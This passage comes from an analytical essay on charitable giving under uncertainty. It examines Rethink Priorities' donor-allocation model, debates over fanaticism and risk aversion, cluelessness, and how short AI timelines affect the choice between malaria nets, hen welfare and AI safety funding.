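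Some moral theories are hard to represent in this form. One commenter said the default inputs put 60% credence in consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results, and that his own credence was far lower. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that its non-consequentialist worldviews only approximate what such theories would recommend, and that it has not yet included virtue ethics.

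### How much an animal counts

Animal charities get no money under a worldview in which animals have no moral weight, so the 46% share depends on how many worldviews count animals and how heavily. The weights draw on Rethink Priorities' earlier Moral Weight Project, led by the philosopher Bob Fischer, which compared how much welfare different species are capable of.

Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the fund, says that a simple formula reproduces the project's results fairly well:

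capacity for welfare relative to a human = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)^k

He finds that k is about 0.188. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, so the formula would give it about 7% of the human capacity for welfare. If capacity for welfare were proportional to neuron count, k would be 1 and the shrimp's share would be one millionth. The formula's 7% is about 70 times the Donor Compass's lowest setting above zero, which is 0.1% and corresponds to a k of 0.5.

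When Grilo asked for a setting near a millionth, Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the questionnaire is deliberately simplified and that donors with detailed views on animals can enter them in its advanced mode. Rethink Priorities also says that small changes in the weights for invertebrates can shift the animal welfare allocation substantially, because there are so many animals.

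The model now separates an animal's moral weight from the probability that it has any moral status. Rethink Priorities illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, there is a 50% chance that chickens feel pain as much as humans do and a 50% chance that they feel nothing. In the second, they certainly feel half as much as humans. Helping chickens has the same expected value in both cases, but only the first is a gamble, so a donor with difference-making risk aversion will prefer the second.

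Once a worldview favours animal charities, raising its moral weights for animals may not change how much they receive. In one example with $100 million, a worldview with 40% credence assigns chickens 0.4 of a human's moral weight, fish 0.3, shrimps 0.1 and other invertebrates 0.05, and is sceptical of the upside. When the money is split between worldviews by credence, this one's entire $40 million share goes to animal charities, including $20 million for cage-free work. Doubling all four weights would leave that total unchanged, though the weights would still matter under methods that average scores.

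Rethink Priorities says animals get a large share of the money because most of the individuals who could be suffering are animals, some programmes help huge numbers of them cheaply, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. It says they don't get all of it because, under some worldviews, future people matter or animals probably don't matter much, and because global health funds can absorb more money before their returns fall.

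### If AI disrupts the other causes

Advanced AI could make today's malaria and hen campaigns pointless, either by causing a catastrophe or by changing the world so much that the problems they address disappear. At launch, the model therefore cut the value of every fund except the AI one by 40%. Davis chose this figure using his own judgement, after informally asking several people who work on cause prioritisation and AI, including some at AI companies. He calls it an approximation without a rigorous model behind it.

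Chris Leong, a commenter who doubted that so much money should go to animals when AI is advancing quickly, asked what the discount covered. Davis replied that raising it to 90% doesn't substantially change the amount for animals or send much more to AI safety. It even lowers the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work.

The scores in the worked examples suggest why. Raising the discount from 40% to 90% divides the value of every other fund by six, but a worldview only moves money if that changes which fund it likes best:

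- By expected value, Sentinel Bio scores ten times as much as the AI fund. At a 40% discount it is still six times ahead, and at 90% it is ahead by about 2%. The AI fund would start to receive money once Sentinel Bio's returns had fallen slightly.
- Under the sceptical worldview, the AI fund has a negative score, so lowering the scores of the others doesn't help it.
- A worldview choosing between malaria nets and hens applies the same discount to both, so its choice stays the same.

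AI's effects on other causes may still be important, but a single discount can't reflect that AI might make one programme useless and another much cheaper. Davis himself suggested that AI might greatly reduce the cost of checking conditions on farms. He also thought biosecurity might deserve a smaller discount, since some AI catastrophes could involve engineered diseases and better protective equipment would help against those too.

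By November, Rethink Priorities had replaced the common discount with a separate multiplier for each fund, along with several other changes.

| Part of the model | At launch in May 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on other causes | one discount for all funds except the AI fund | a multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 |
| Distant effects | one weight per period | separate factors for effects that fade and for effects nobody can judge as good or bad |
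| Extreme simulation results | handled within eight risk profiles | a separate setting for how far to distrust them |
| Animals | one moral weight per species | a probability of moral status and a separate weight |
| Combining worldviews | nine methods | six methods |

The new factor for effects that nobody can judge reflects cluelessness, which means being unable to say even roughly whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. Donors can now ignore distant effects for that reason without also assuming that those effects will fade. The changes make donors' assumptions easier to express, but they don't provide better evidence about how much AI safety grants reduce the risk.

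### Guesses and averages

Most criticism of the model concerns its inputs. Grilo asked how the team had estimated the value of cage-free campaigns by The Humane League, an animal charity. Rethink Priorities had two figures. Animal Charity Evaluators, which reviews animal charities, estimated that the campaigns helped 11 hens per dollar in 2025, with a range of 2 to 44. The Humane League itself reported 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024.

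To combine the two estimates, Duffy first multiplied the charity's figure by 6 to 15, because it left out the benefit of bringing reforms forward. She then cut the result by 70%, a rough guess at how much less the next dollar achieves than the average one. She averaged this with the evaluator's estimate and got 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

Grilo objected that the evaluator's 11 hens per dollar was also an average, covering $7.65 million of past spending, and should have been cut too. Duffy agreed that marginal cost-effectiveness is what matters, but said averages were the best estimates the team could find. Halving the evaluator's estimate would have lowered the combined figure from 10 hens to between 6 and 7. A fund that aims to send the next dollar where it does the most good should consistently correct for the gap between average and marginal cost-effectiveness, because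 the size of the correction could differ a lot between hens, malaria and AI.

The exchange also led Duffy to correct a typo in the published range. This supports one of Rethink Priorities' main arguments for explicit models, that outsiders can check them more easily than they can check a funder's intuitions.

Most inputs in the model are single best guesses, not ranges. Rethink Priorities plans to change this, and says nobody should read its allocation as correct to the nearest percentage point. In May it promised a detailed analysis of how the split responds to different assumptions. It was still preparing that analysis in November, so donors can't yet see how much the AI fund's share would change if, for example, the fund's grants were half as likely to backfire.

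Grilo also objects that cage-free campaigns have side effects on insects. Hens in different conditions need different amounts of feed, which changes how much land farmers use and so how many ants and termites live in the soil. He estimates that this affects insects' welfare far more than the campaigns help hens, but he can't tell whether the effect is good or bad. A donor with strong difference-making risk aversion might then prefer to do nothing, which would undermine the 2023 finding about hens.

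Duffy replied that the team leaves out such indirect effects because it has no framework for estimating them fairly across causes. Grilo pointed out that the model includes the effects that preventing extinction would have more than 500 years from now, which are also very uncertain. Duffy answered that researchers already have methods for modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether fewer soil insects would be good or bad. This is a reasonable basis for a first version, but in worldviews that count the far future, it favours AI safety over global health because the model leaves out global health's lasting effects.

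### The team behind the model

Nick Laing, another commenter, worried about who had made these judgement calls. He asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests based on their published work, and concluded that half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and that none had a special interest in global health. He argued that good researchers can reach opposite conclusions when a project involves hundreds of subjective choices, so a more balanced team would have been better.

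Davis replied that Laing had listed the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis himself has started a global health charity, managed an animal welfare fund and supported AI projects. He said that people in each cause had accused his organisation of favouring the others. He asked critics to say which inputs they thought were wrong.

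Laing's mistake is understandable. Rethink Priorities says it drew the project team mostly from two of its research groups, and he had looked at the web page for one of them. Davis's request for specific criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. Critics who dispute one moral weight or discount at a time would struggle to detect a slight bias in the same direction across many small choices. Models built by other groups would be a better check, and both men said they would welcome them.

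Rethink Priorities also has financial ties to all of the eight recipients it compares except Sentinel Bio. It discloses that it has received grants from Longview, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund and Coefficient Giving, which runs the Lead Exposure Action Fund, and that GiveWell has paid it for research. It says it plays no part in those funders' grant decisions and does its own analysis of their funds. The ties cover all three cause areas, so they don't obviously favour one, but they could make the team less willing to score any of these funders harshly.

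### What the model leaves out

The Frontier AI Fund is the only AI safety fund in the model, and the examples score it as a whole, so they can't show whether technical research does more good than policy work, or whether a small organisation outside the fund would use the money better. Rethink Priorities hopes to assess other funds, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and says that leaving a fund out isn't a judgement of its quality.

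The model also treats grants as more independent than they are. One badly judged campaign for AI regulation could make legislators less willing to listen to other groups, whereas a failed health programme in one country rarely harms a programme in another. Rethink Priorities says this problem may be greatest for AI, where several organisations try to influence the same governments. The model also omits crowding out, although a large funder may replace a donation in one field and not in another.

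The model excludes donations to political candidates because Rethink Priorities is an American public charity, which can't legally support or oppose candidates for office. The model can cover a group that lobbies for AI regulation, but it can't compare that group with the campaign of a candidate who promises to vote for the same rules.

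## Should a donor follow expected value when the odds are tiny or unknown?

Rethink Priorities can include several attitudes to risk in one model, but a donor making a single gift has to act on one of them. The usual choice is expected value, under which a 1 in 100 million chance of saving 8 billion people is as good as saving 80 people for certain.

A gift to AI safety research has a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe. Clatterbuck (2024) reports in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* that researchers who study existential risk typically expect an effective project to reduce that risk by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points per $1 billion. At those rates, the chance that a $10,000 gift prevents a catastrophe is between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 100 million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the gift saves between 0.8 and 80 lives in expectation, but it almost certainly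 saves no one. The same $10,000 spent on malaria saves about two lives in expectation, and probably saves at least one.

Critics compare such gifts to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance the promise is honest seems to justify paying. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replies that people worried about AI generally distrust that reasoning too and don't depend on it. Clatterbuck's range supports this reply. If the whole field spent $10 billion at those rates, it would remove between 0.01 and 1 percentage points of risk. One gift is very unlikely to make the difference mainly because it is a tiny part of the total effort, like one vote in a national election.

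The comparison with the mugger is fairer when the argument relies on astronomical numbers of future people. If 10²⁴ people could live in the future, a gift with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of securing their existence is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, but nobody can tell odds that small from odds a million times smaller.

### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either pay for bednets that will certainly save one life or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly lead nowhere, but there is a tiny chance that it allows infinitely many happy lives to exist. The research has the higher expected value even if its odds of success are 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Philosophers call it fanaticism to hold that, however good the sure thing and however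 small the chance, some large enough prize makes the gamble better.

Fanaticism is hard to reject consistently, though most people reject it immediately. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good trade, but after 50,000 of them the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

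In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, someone who takes every swap is reckless, which is nearly the same as being a fanatic, and someone who refuses one of them no matter how large the prize grows is timid. The only other option is to deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how good things can get, but this has odd results. Suppose ten billion happy years would bring someone very close to the ceiling, and they can choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first gives them ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but one second more misery than the first on tails. A timid person may refuse the second bet because of that extra second. A ceiling also makes the value of helping people depend on events far away. If distant galaxies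 have long been full of happy people, total value is already close to the ceiling, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter.

Wilkinson's most ambitious argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know little. Suppose a donor prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. The donor is also unsure how much good and bad happened in the Indus Valley, and the possible totals span millions of lives' worth of value in both directions. Saving one life hardly changes the chance that the world's total value reaches any given level, and a gamble with a large enough prize raises that chance by more at every level, so the donor has to judge the gamble better. But the donor also knows that if archaeologists settled what happened there, they would prefer the sure life again, whatever the findings.

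Fanatics run into a similar inconsistency. The St Petersburg gamble gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, which makes its expected value infinite. A fanatic who has played it once would swap the result, whatever it was, for a second go, even though the two gambles are identical. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view has a version of this problem. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds neither the Indus Valley argument nor a related one by Beckstead and Thomas persuasive. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality.

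Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless people have to rank any chance of an infinite good above any finite good. Such people have no special reason to support AI safety, because they should look for whichever project has the best chance of infinite value, and that could easily be positronium research or a religious mission.

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring very small probabilities. He argues that we live only once and make too few decisions for extreme long shots to average out. Wilkinson grants that this makes sense for planning one's own life, but replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, and that across all of them long shots eventually succeed.

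Setting the threshold is also difficult. In a lottery with a million tickets, the probability of each result may fall below it, but nobody should ignore every result. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that people who ignore small probabilities need a rule for such cases and that an acceptable one is hard to find. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the very best and very worst results, except to break ties. Under this rule, someone just above the threshold should still give up any improvement in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in the odds.

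A probability threshold is especially awkward for donors because whether a project passes can depend on how many people fund it. Suppose people ignore chances below 1 in 100,000, and $1 billion removes 0.01 percentage points of risk. A funder with $200 million then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and should take it seriously. If 20,000 people each give $10,000 to the same projects, each should treat their own gift as worthless, although together they achieve just as much. The rule makes more sense when applied to the combined effort, and it then excludes far fewer AI safety projects. Petra Kosonen argues, according to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that the case for improving the far future can survive even if people discount small probabilities.

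A donor therefore doesn't have to settle the dispute over fanaticism before giving to AI safety for the sake of people alive today. The dispute matters most to a donor who expects the gift to reduce risk too little to compete with malaria nets, but gives anyway because of 10²⁴ future people.

### Pulling rough estimates towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky raised a different objection in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He argued that donors should trust a rough estimate less than a careful one, even if each is as likely to be too high as too low. His example was a beer-ranking website that adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

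The average score is the site's prior for a beer nobody has reviewed. Donors can do the same with charities by starting from a prior for how cost-effective such projects usually are, then moving towards the new estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. GiveWell asked Dario Amodei to work out the mathematics. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is an average of the two, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation). With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this simplifies to:

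adjusted estimate = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging. If a stranger promises a benefit of X and the claim is so rough that its error is also X, the adjusted estimate is X ÷ (1 + X²). That is about 0.1 for a promise of 10 and about 0.001 for 1,000, so exaggeration makes the offer less attractive.

This version uses ordinary units, but estimates of cost-effectiveness tend to be wrong by multiples, so powers of ten are a more natural scale. On that scale, 0 means as good as a benchmark charity, 1 means ten times as good and 3 means a thousand times as good. Karnofsky noted that his analysis extends to this scale but didn't work through it.

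Suppose an AI safety project looks 1,000 times as good as the benchmark, with an error of 2, so the true figure could easily be 100 times higher or lower. Its adjusted estimate is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6, or about 4 times the benchmark (10⁰·⁶). A health programme looks only 10 times as good as the benchmark, but its error is 0.5. Its adjusted estimate is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, or about 6 times the benchmark, which puts it ahead of the AI safety project.

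But 4 and 6 are medians, and a donor who maximises expected value needs means. Small chances of very high values pull a mean far above the median, especially when a lot of uncertainty remains. After the adjustment, the mean is about 33 for the AI project and 11 for the health programme, so the AI project ranks first again.

| Spread of the prior (standard deviation) | AI project: median and mean | Health programme: median and mean |
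|---|---|---|
| 1 (a factor of 10) | 4 and 33 | 6 and 11 |
| 0.5 (a factor of about 3) | 1.5 and 2.8 | 3.2 and 4.4 |

With the wider prior, a donor who maximises expected value should choose the AI project, even though it has a 58% chance of being the worse of the two. It has only about a 6% chance of being more than 100 times as good as the benchmark, but those outcomes account for more than two-thirds of its expected value. With the narrower prior, the health programme has the higher median and mean. The choice therefore depends on how often projects are hundreds of times as good as the benchmark, and no one has reliable data on that.

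Under the wider prior, a project that nobody has studied has a median of 1 but a mean of 14, so it beats the well-studied health programme. Donors who find this absurd have reason to think the prior gives too much weight to extraordinary successes. In this example, the adjustment cuts the AI project's advantage over the health programme from a hundredfold to threefold. It doesn't rule out donating to AI safety, and Karnofsky has said it doesn't rule out giving to reduce existential risk.

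Choosing between many options is another reason to adjust. Suppose ten charities are equally good, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The charity with the highest estimate will typically look about 30 times as good as it is. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) connects it to Karnofsky's argument. It especially affects donors who search widely for the most cost-effective charity.

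GiveWell also objects to basing a decision on one chain of reasoning, however carefully its author adjusts the inputs. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes an alternative called cluster thinking, in which people are more hesitant to act on reasoning they are less sure of. This protects donors from a badly mistaken model but makes their reasoning harder for others to check.

### What a cautious donor is afraid of

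Some donors reject expected value because they are averse to bad outcomes, to making no difference or to unknown probabilities, the three attitudes that Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* distinguishes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk shows why these attitudes can lead to opposite choices. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, her formula is:

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

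Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight a person gives it. Someone who maximises expected value sets r(p) equal to p. A cautious person uses a lower weight, such as p², which gives a 90% chance a weight of 81%.

In the earlier example, a $1 million gift either saves 200 lives for certain with nets or reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If humanity has a 90% chance of survival without the gift, reducing the extinction risk raises that chance to 90.0001%. When a cautious donor applies the formula to the state of the world, this increases the weight on survival by 1.8 in a million, so reducing the risk is worth 14,400 lives. If the donor instead applies the formula to the difference the gift makes, the one-in-a-million chance of success gets a weight of one in a trillion, and reducing the risk is worth less than a hundredth of a life.

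| Donor's attitude | Value of nets (lives) | Value of AI safety (lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | 200 | 8,000 |
| Averse to bad outcomes | 200 | 14,400 |
| Averse to making no difference | 200 | 0.008 |

Aversion to bad outcomes favours AI safety much more when the donor's aim is to prevent a disaster than when it is to bring about a vast and happy future. If the chance of such a future is only 1%, a donor who weights a probability p as p² gives a small increase in that chance about a fiftieth of the weight that expected value would.

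Aversion to making no difference counts even more heavily against projects that may backfire. Rethink Priorities found that even a slight aversion of this kind made existential risk projects with a high chance of backfiring rate worse than doing nothing.

Better evidence about the odds could change the mind of a donor who dislikes unknown probabilities, but it wouldn't satisfy one who is unwilling to spend money that will probably achieve nothing.

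*On the Desire to Make a Difference* (Greaves et al.) argues that caring about making a difference oneself conflicts with benevolence, because a benevolent person wants the world to be better and shouldn't mind who improves it. Suppose 10,000 donors can each either save two lives for certain or take an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 10,000. If they all want to be sure of making a difference, they choose the certain option and save 20,000 lives in total. If they all take the chance, they save 100,000 on average and have about a 99.7% chance of saving more than 20,000.

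This argument is strong against people who say their only aim is to help others, but weaker against those who think they are particularly responsible for what their own money does. Wanting a visible result can also protect donors from persuasive but worthless projects, though a donor worried about such projects could instead lower the estimated chance of success.

### When nobody knows whether a gift helps

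Attitudes to risk can't help a donor who doesn't know whether a donation's expected effects are good or bad. Greaves described this problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across the road may delay a driver, change which children are conceived that night, and lead centuries later to a saint or a tyrant. Greaves doesn't think this should worry us much, because we have no more reason to expect the tyrant than the saint, and the possibilities cancel out.

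She thinks the problem is harder when there are specific reasons on both sides. Saving children from malaria may change the size of a country's population, its economy and its politics, and each of these changes may have good or bad effects that last for generations. The arguments on each side are different, so there is no obvious reason for them to cancel out, but they are too weak to show whether the good effects outweigh the bad.

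In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers donors who have a range of reasonable probabilities instead of one exact figure. Under a rule called maximality, a donor may choose any option unless another is better on every probability in the range. Suppose one charity saves 200 lives now for $1 million and another saves 20, but each gift also has long-run effects worth anywhere from minus 1,000 to plus 1,000 lives. The first charity could be up to 2,180 lives better or up to 1,820 lives worse, so a donor may choose either. Mogensen concludes that a longtermist who takes such uncertainty seriously may be unable to say that a leading malaria charity is better than one that grants wishes to sick children.

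The probability that an AI safety grant backfires can also be uncertain. If it is somewhere between 30% and 60%, and the harm would be as large as the intended benefit, the grant's expected value lies between 40% and minus 20% of that benefit.

One reply is that people should settle on a best guess anyway, because they have to act. Someone who says the chance is between 30% and 60% can still ask which side of 50% they would bet on. A single figure lets them rank their options again, but a small change in that figure may change the ranking. In this example, moving from 45% to 55% turns a good grant into a harmful one.

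Longtermists often reply that cluelessness is a reason to choose projects whose main purpose is to improve the long run. Malaria charities affect the distant future by accident, whereas people design AI safety projects to affect it and can at least look for ways they might fail. It's fair to say that more thought about the distant future goes into AI safety projects, but that thinking may still be wrong. People can also disagree for years about whether a grant helped or harmed, as they have over the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

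Other donors set aside the effects they can't judge and act on those they can. This supports malaria nets, hen welfare campaigns and any AI safety work that would protect people alive today. The rule is practical, but it ignores what may be the largest effects of a gift, and the result can depend on which effects the donor sets aside. Cluelessness alone doesn't favour global health, because the long-run effects of malaria nets are as hard to judge as those of other donations.

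### Dividing the money between worldviews

Large funders rarely base all their giving on one answer to these questions. In 2016, Open Philanthropy adopted a policy called worldview diversification, which meant devoting substantial money to each worldview it found highly plausible. Its AI safety teams could then accept long odds while its global health teams looked for stronger evidence.

Diminishing returns can justify such a split even for a funder who cares only about expected value. Suppose donors already give AI safety $300 million, and the next dollar there does 10 units of good. Returns are logarithmic, so that figure halves each time the total doubles. A dollar for global health does 3 units of good however much the funder gives. A funder with $1 billion should give AI safety $700 million, which raises the field's total to $1 billion and lowers the value of its next dollar to 3 units.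 The remaining $300 million should go to global health.

A $10,000 gift to AI safety would lower the value of the next dollar there only from 10 to 9.9997 units, so AI safety should get the whole gift. Splitting the money equally would give up 35% of the expected good. For the same reason, a donor who thinks global health does more good per dollar should give the full amount there.

Moral uncertainty alone doesn't change this result. A donor who can average each charity's score across worldviews will nearly always find that one charity scores highest. Large funders have further reasons to split their donations. Splitting lets them build expertise in several fields and keep their options open in case they change their minds, but small donors gain little from either.

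Small donors therefore need some other reason to split their gifts. They may think fairness between worldviews requires it, or want to be sure of helping someone. Even a donor who favours fairness can apply it to everyone's giving combined, and send the whole gift to a cause that gets less than its fair share.

### Paying for information first

Karnofsky complained that people who take rough estimates literally have no reason to investigate them. He imagined someone who lets a child drown rather than ruin a $1,000 suit, because of a wild guess that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. The complaint is fair when people treat the guess as final. But a donor who maximises expected value should pay to improve a guess if doing so might lead to a different choice that does enough extra good to justify the expense.

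In the earlier example with the wider prior, the AI project's mean is 33 and the health programme's is 11, so the donor would choose the AI project without further research. Suppose a study could reveal exactly how good the AI project is. About 68% of the time, the donor would switch to the health programme after seeing the answer. Choosing after the study would raise the expected result from about 33 to 39 per dollar, so the donor could spend up to 14% of the budget on the study and still expect a better result.

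That is $14 million for a funder with $100 million, enough to pay many researchers. For a donor with $10,000 it is $1,400, which buys a few days of expert time at most. Small donors can solve this problem by pooling their money, for example in a donor lottery. If 100 people each put in $1,000, the winner decides where the whole $100,000 goes. Each person has the same expected influence as before, but only the winner has to do the research, and the sum is large enough to justify it.

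No study of AI safety can give the perfect answer assumed here, because investigators can judge a team's work but can't observe how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Information is therefore worth more when comparing two AI safety charities than when comparing AI safety with malaria nets.

### Funding many long shots

A funder can also make long odds less worrying by backing many projects. If 500 campaigns each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao makes the related argument that if people consider a long series of decisions together, all but the most risk-averse would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value.

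This works well for a funder that supports reforms of shipping law, housing and drug approval, because failure in one field needn't affect the others. AI safety grants are less independent, because they all aim to prevent the same catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 grants each remove 0.001 percentage points of risk. Together they remove one point, but there is still a 99% chance that they make no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. Spreading money across research projects protects a funder against backing one bad idea, but it doesn't make success likely the way 500 separate campaigns do.

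## Do short AI timelines change which cause to fund, and when to give?

A gift that takes ten years to produce results may achieve little if AI transforms the world in five. Money that a donor saves for later may also arrive too late to make AI safer.

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work differ by about twenty years. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, sees a roughly 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047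 for superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. Its definition requires the AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

### Does AI make other causes pointless?

Some effective altruists think short timelines settle the choice of cause. The forum post *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* states the view in its title, and a reply to it notes that 80,000 Hours and William MacAskill have already made AGI their main focus. Written out in steps, the argument is:

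1. Nearly everything about the future depends on how the arrival of advanced AI goes, so work in other fields has no lasting effect of its own.
2. The only effective thing to do is therefore to help that transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI safety helps it go well.
4. So only direct work on AI safety is effective.

People defend step 1 in different ways. Optimists expect a friendly superintelligence to eradicate malaria and end factory farming. Pessimists expect a hostile one to kill everyone, including the people and animals that other charities have helped. Others think AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be useless, so donors should save their money until they can see what is needed.

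Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities reply to the optimists that many problems persist for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the funding and infrastructure for delivering them, a loss estimated to cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. Factory farming may be harder for AI to end than malaria, because it has an industry behind it that could use AI to defend it. An AI system that does what most people want might make factory farms larger and more efficient, since most people eat meat.

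They also argued that building enough capacity to replace farmed meat would take years. A commenter answered that AI could design better factories and investors could build many at once, perhaps within a couple of years. The researchers conceded that this part of their case was weak, and said laws and eating habits were the more important barriers. Cheap meat substitutes might change those habits quickly, but nobody has good evidence about how quickly.

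The pessimists' version of the argument is weaker than it seems, because even if there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, other charities' work still matters in the remaining 90% of cases. Nuclear war would also make most current projects pointless, but few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing it.

The advice to wait until the new world is clearer relies on predicting a sudden and complete break. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, one of three things would occur by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional weapons still mattered. A field that stops work while it waits also loses its experts. If the future is too unpredictable to plan a campaign for hens, it may also be too unpredictable for much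 AI safety work.

Step 3 is doubtful even for people who accept the first two. AI might help terrorists design a biological weapon, for instance, which would make restricting sales of the ingredients more valuable. MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, urges the movement to help society through the transition to AGI in ways beyond traditional AI safety, such as studying the welfare of AI systems and preventing a few people from gaining too much power.

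These objections refute the claim that other causes are useless, but they leave open whether AI safety does far more good. One critic complained that Clatterbuck's team had set aside the best argument for prioritising AI. The team said it had deliberately kept to the narrower question.

Another commenter proposed the milder claim that advanced AI cuts the value of other causes by 50% to 90%. Clatterbuck replied that no single percentage can replace the extreme version, because AI could also make some problems worse, which would make work on them more valuable.

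A discount of that size would change some decisions. If malaria nets keep 30% of their value, GiveWell's cost per life rises from $5,000 to about $16,700. AI safety would then be more cost-effective than nets on the $12,500 estimate from the earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, but still not on the $80,000 implied by the minimum effect of Shulman and Thornley's package. On Lifland's figure of $375, AI safety is more cost-effective with or without the discount.

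### A net, a hen campaign and a vaccine

The effect of short timelines on a gift depends mostly on how soon it pays off. Suppose a donor gives money at the start of 2027 to one of three programmes:

- Bednets go up almost immediately and protect children evenly over about three years.
- A cage-free campaign helps hens evenly over ten years.
- A vaccine programme achieves nothing for ten years and then saves lives evenly over the next twenty.

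The table shows how much of each benefit arrives before advanced AI does. The dates come from Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, which compares scenarios in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The scenarios are not forecasts, and the last column weights them equally only for illustration.

| Gift | Benefit delivered by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 | Average |
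|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 33% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Cage-free campaign | 10% | 90% | 100% | 67% |
| Vaccine programme | 0% | 0% | 45% | 15% |

If benefits that come after AI's arrival count for nothing, the vaccine programme must look about five times as cost-effective as nets before this adjustment to match them after it. Nets and the hen campaign lose much less, so short timelines don't change how those two rank against each other unless they were already close. If there is only a 50% chance that AI makes the remaining benefits worthless, the average share of benefits kept rises to 89% for nets, 83% for the hen campaign and 58% for the vaccine programme.

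The table overstates the benefit of nets if AI kills everyone. A child whom a net saves in 2027 might otherwise live another 60 years, but would get at most nine if the catastrophe came at the end of 2035. If AI goes well, the child will live to enjoy its benefits. Hens on egg farms live only a year or two, so most of the hens the campaign helps will have had the full benefit before AI arrives.

### Slow and fast safety projects

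Short timelines also reduce the value of some AI safety work. Outreach to school and university students takes years to produce researchers, so Forethought considers it much less valuable if automated AI research arrives in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. The same applies to building up AI safety research in China and to supporting junior politicians who may later hold national office. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing methods, however, are most valuable if timelines are short.

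A donor's choice between slow and fast projects depends on when they expect automated research to arrive. Suppose student outreach does 10 units of good if it arrives in 2035 and none if it arrives in 2027. A tool for testing current models does 6 units if automated research arrives in 2027 and 4 if it arrives in 2035, because others would have built something similar by then. The tool does more good in expectation only if the chance of arrival in 2027 is above 50%.

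This doesn't mean donors should always plan for the likeliest date. They should also ask how much their money could achieve in each scenario, which Forethought calls leverage. For work to prevent AI from seizing power, the value of planning for a scenario is:

probability of the scenario × risk the work removes × value of the future if AI doesn't take over

Two researchers at Forethought estimated the last factor separately. One put it 29% higher with automated AI research in 2035 than in 2027, and the other 54% higher, partly because a fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the 2027 scenario deserves priority only if the work can reduce risk by at least 29% to 54% more there than in the 2035 scenario.

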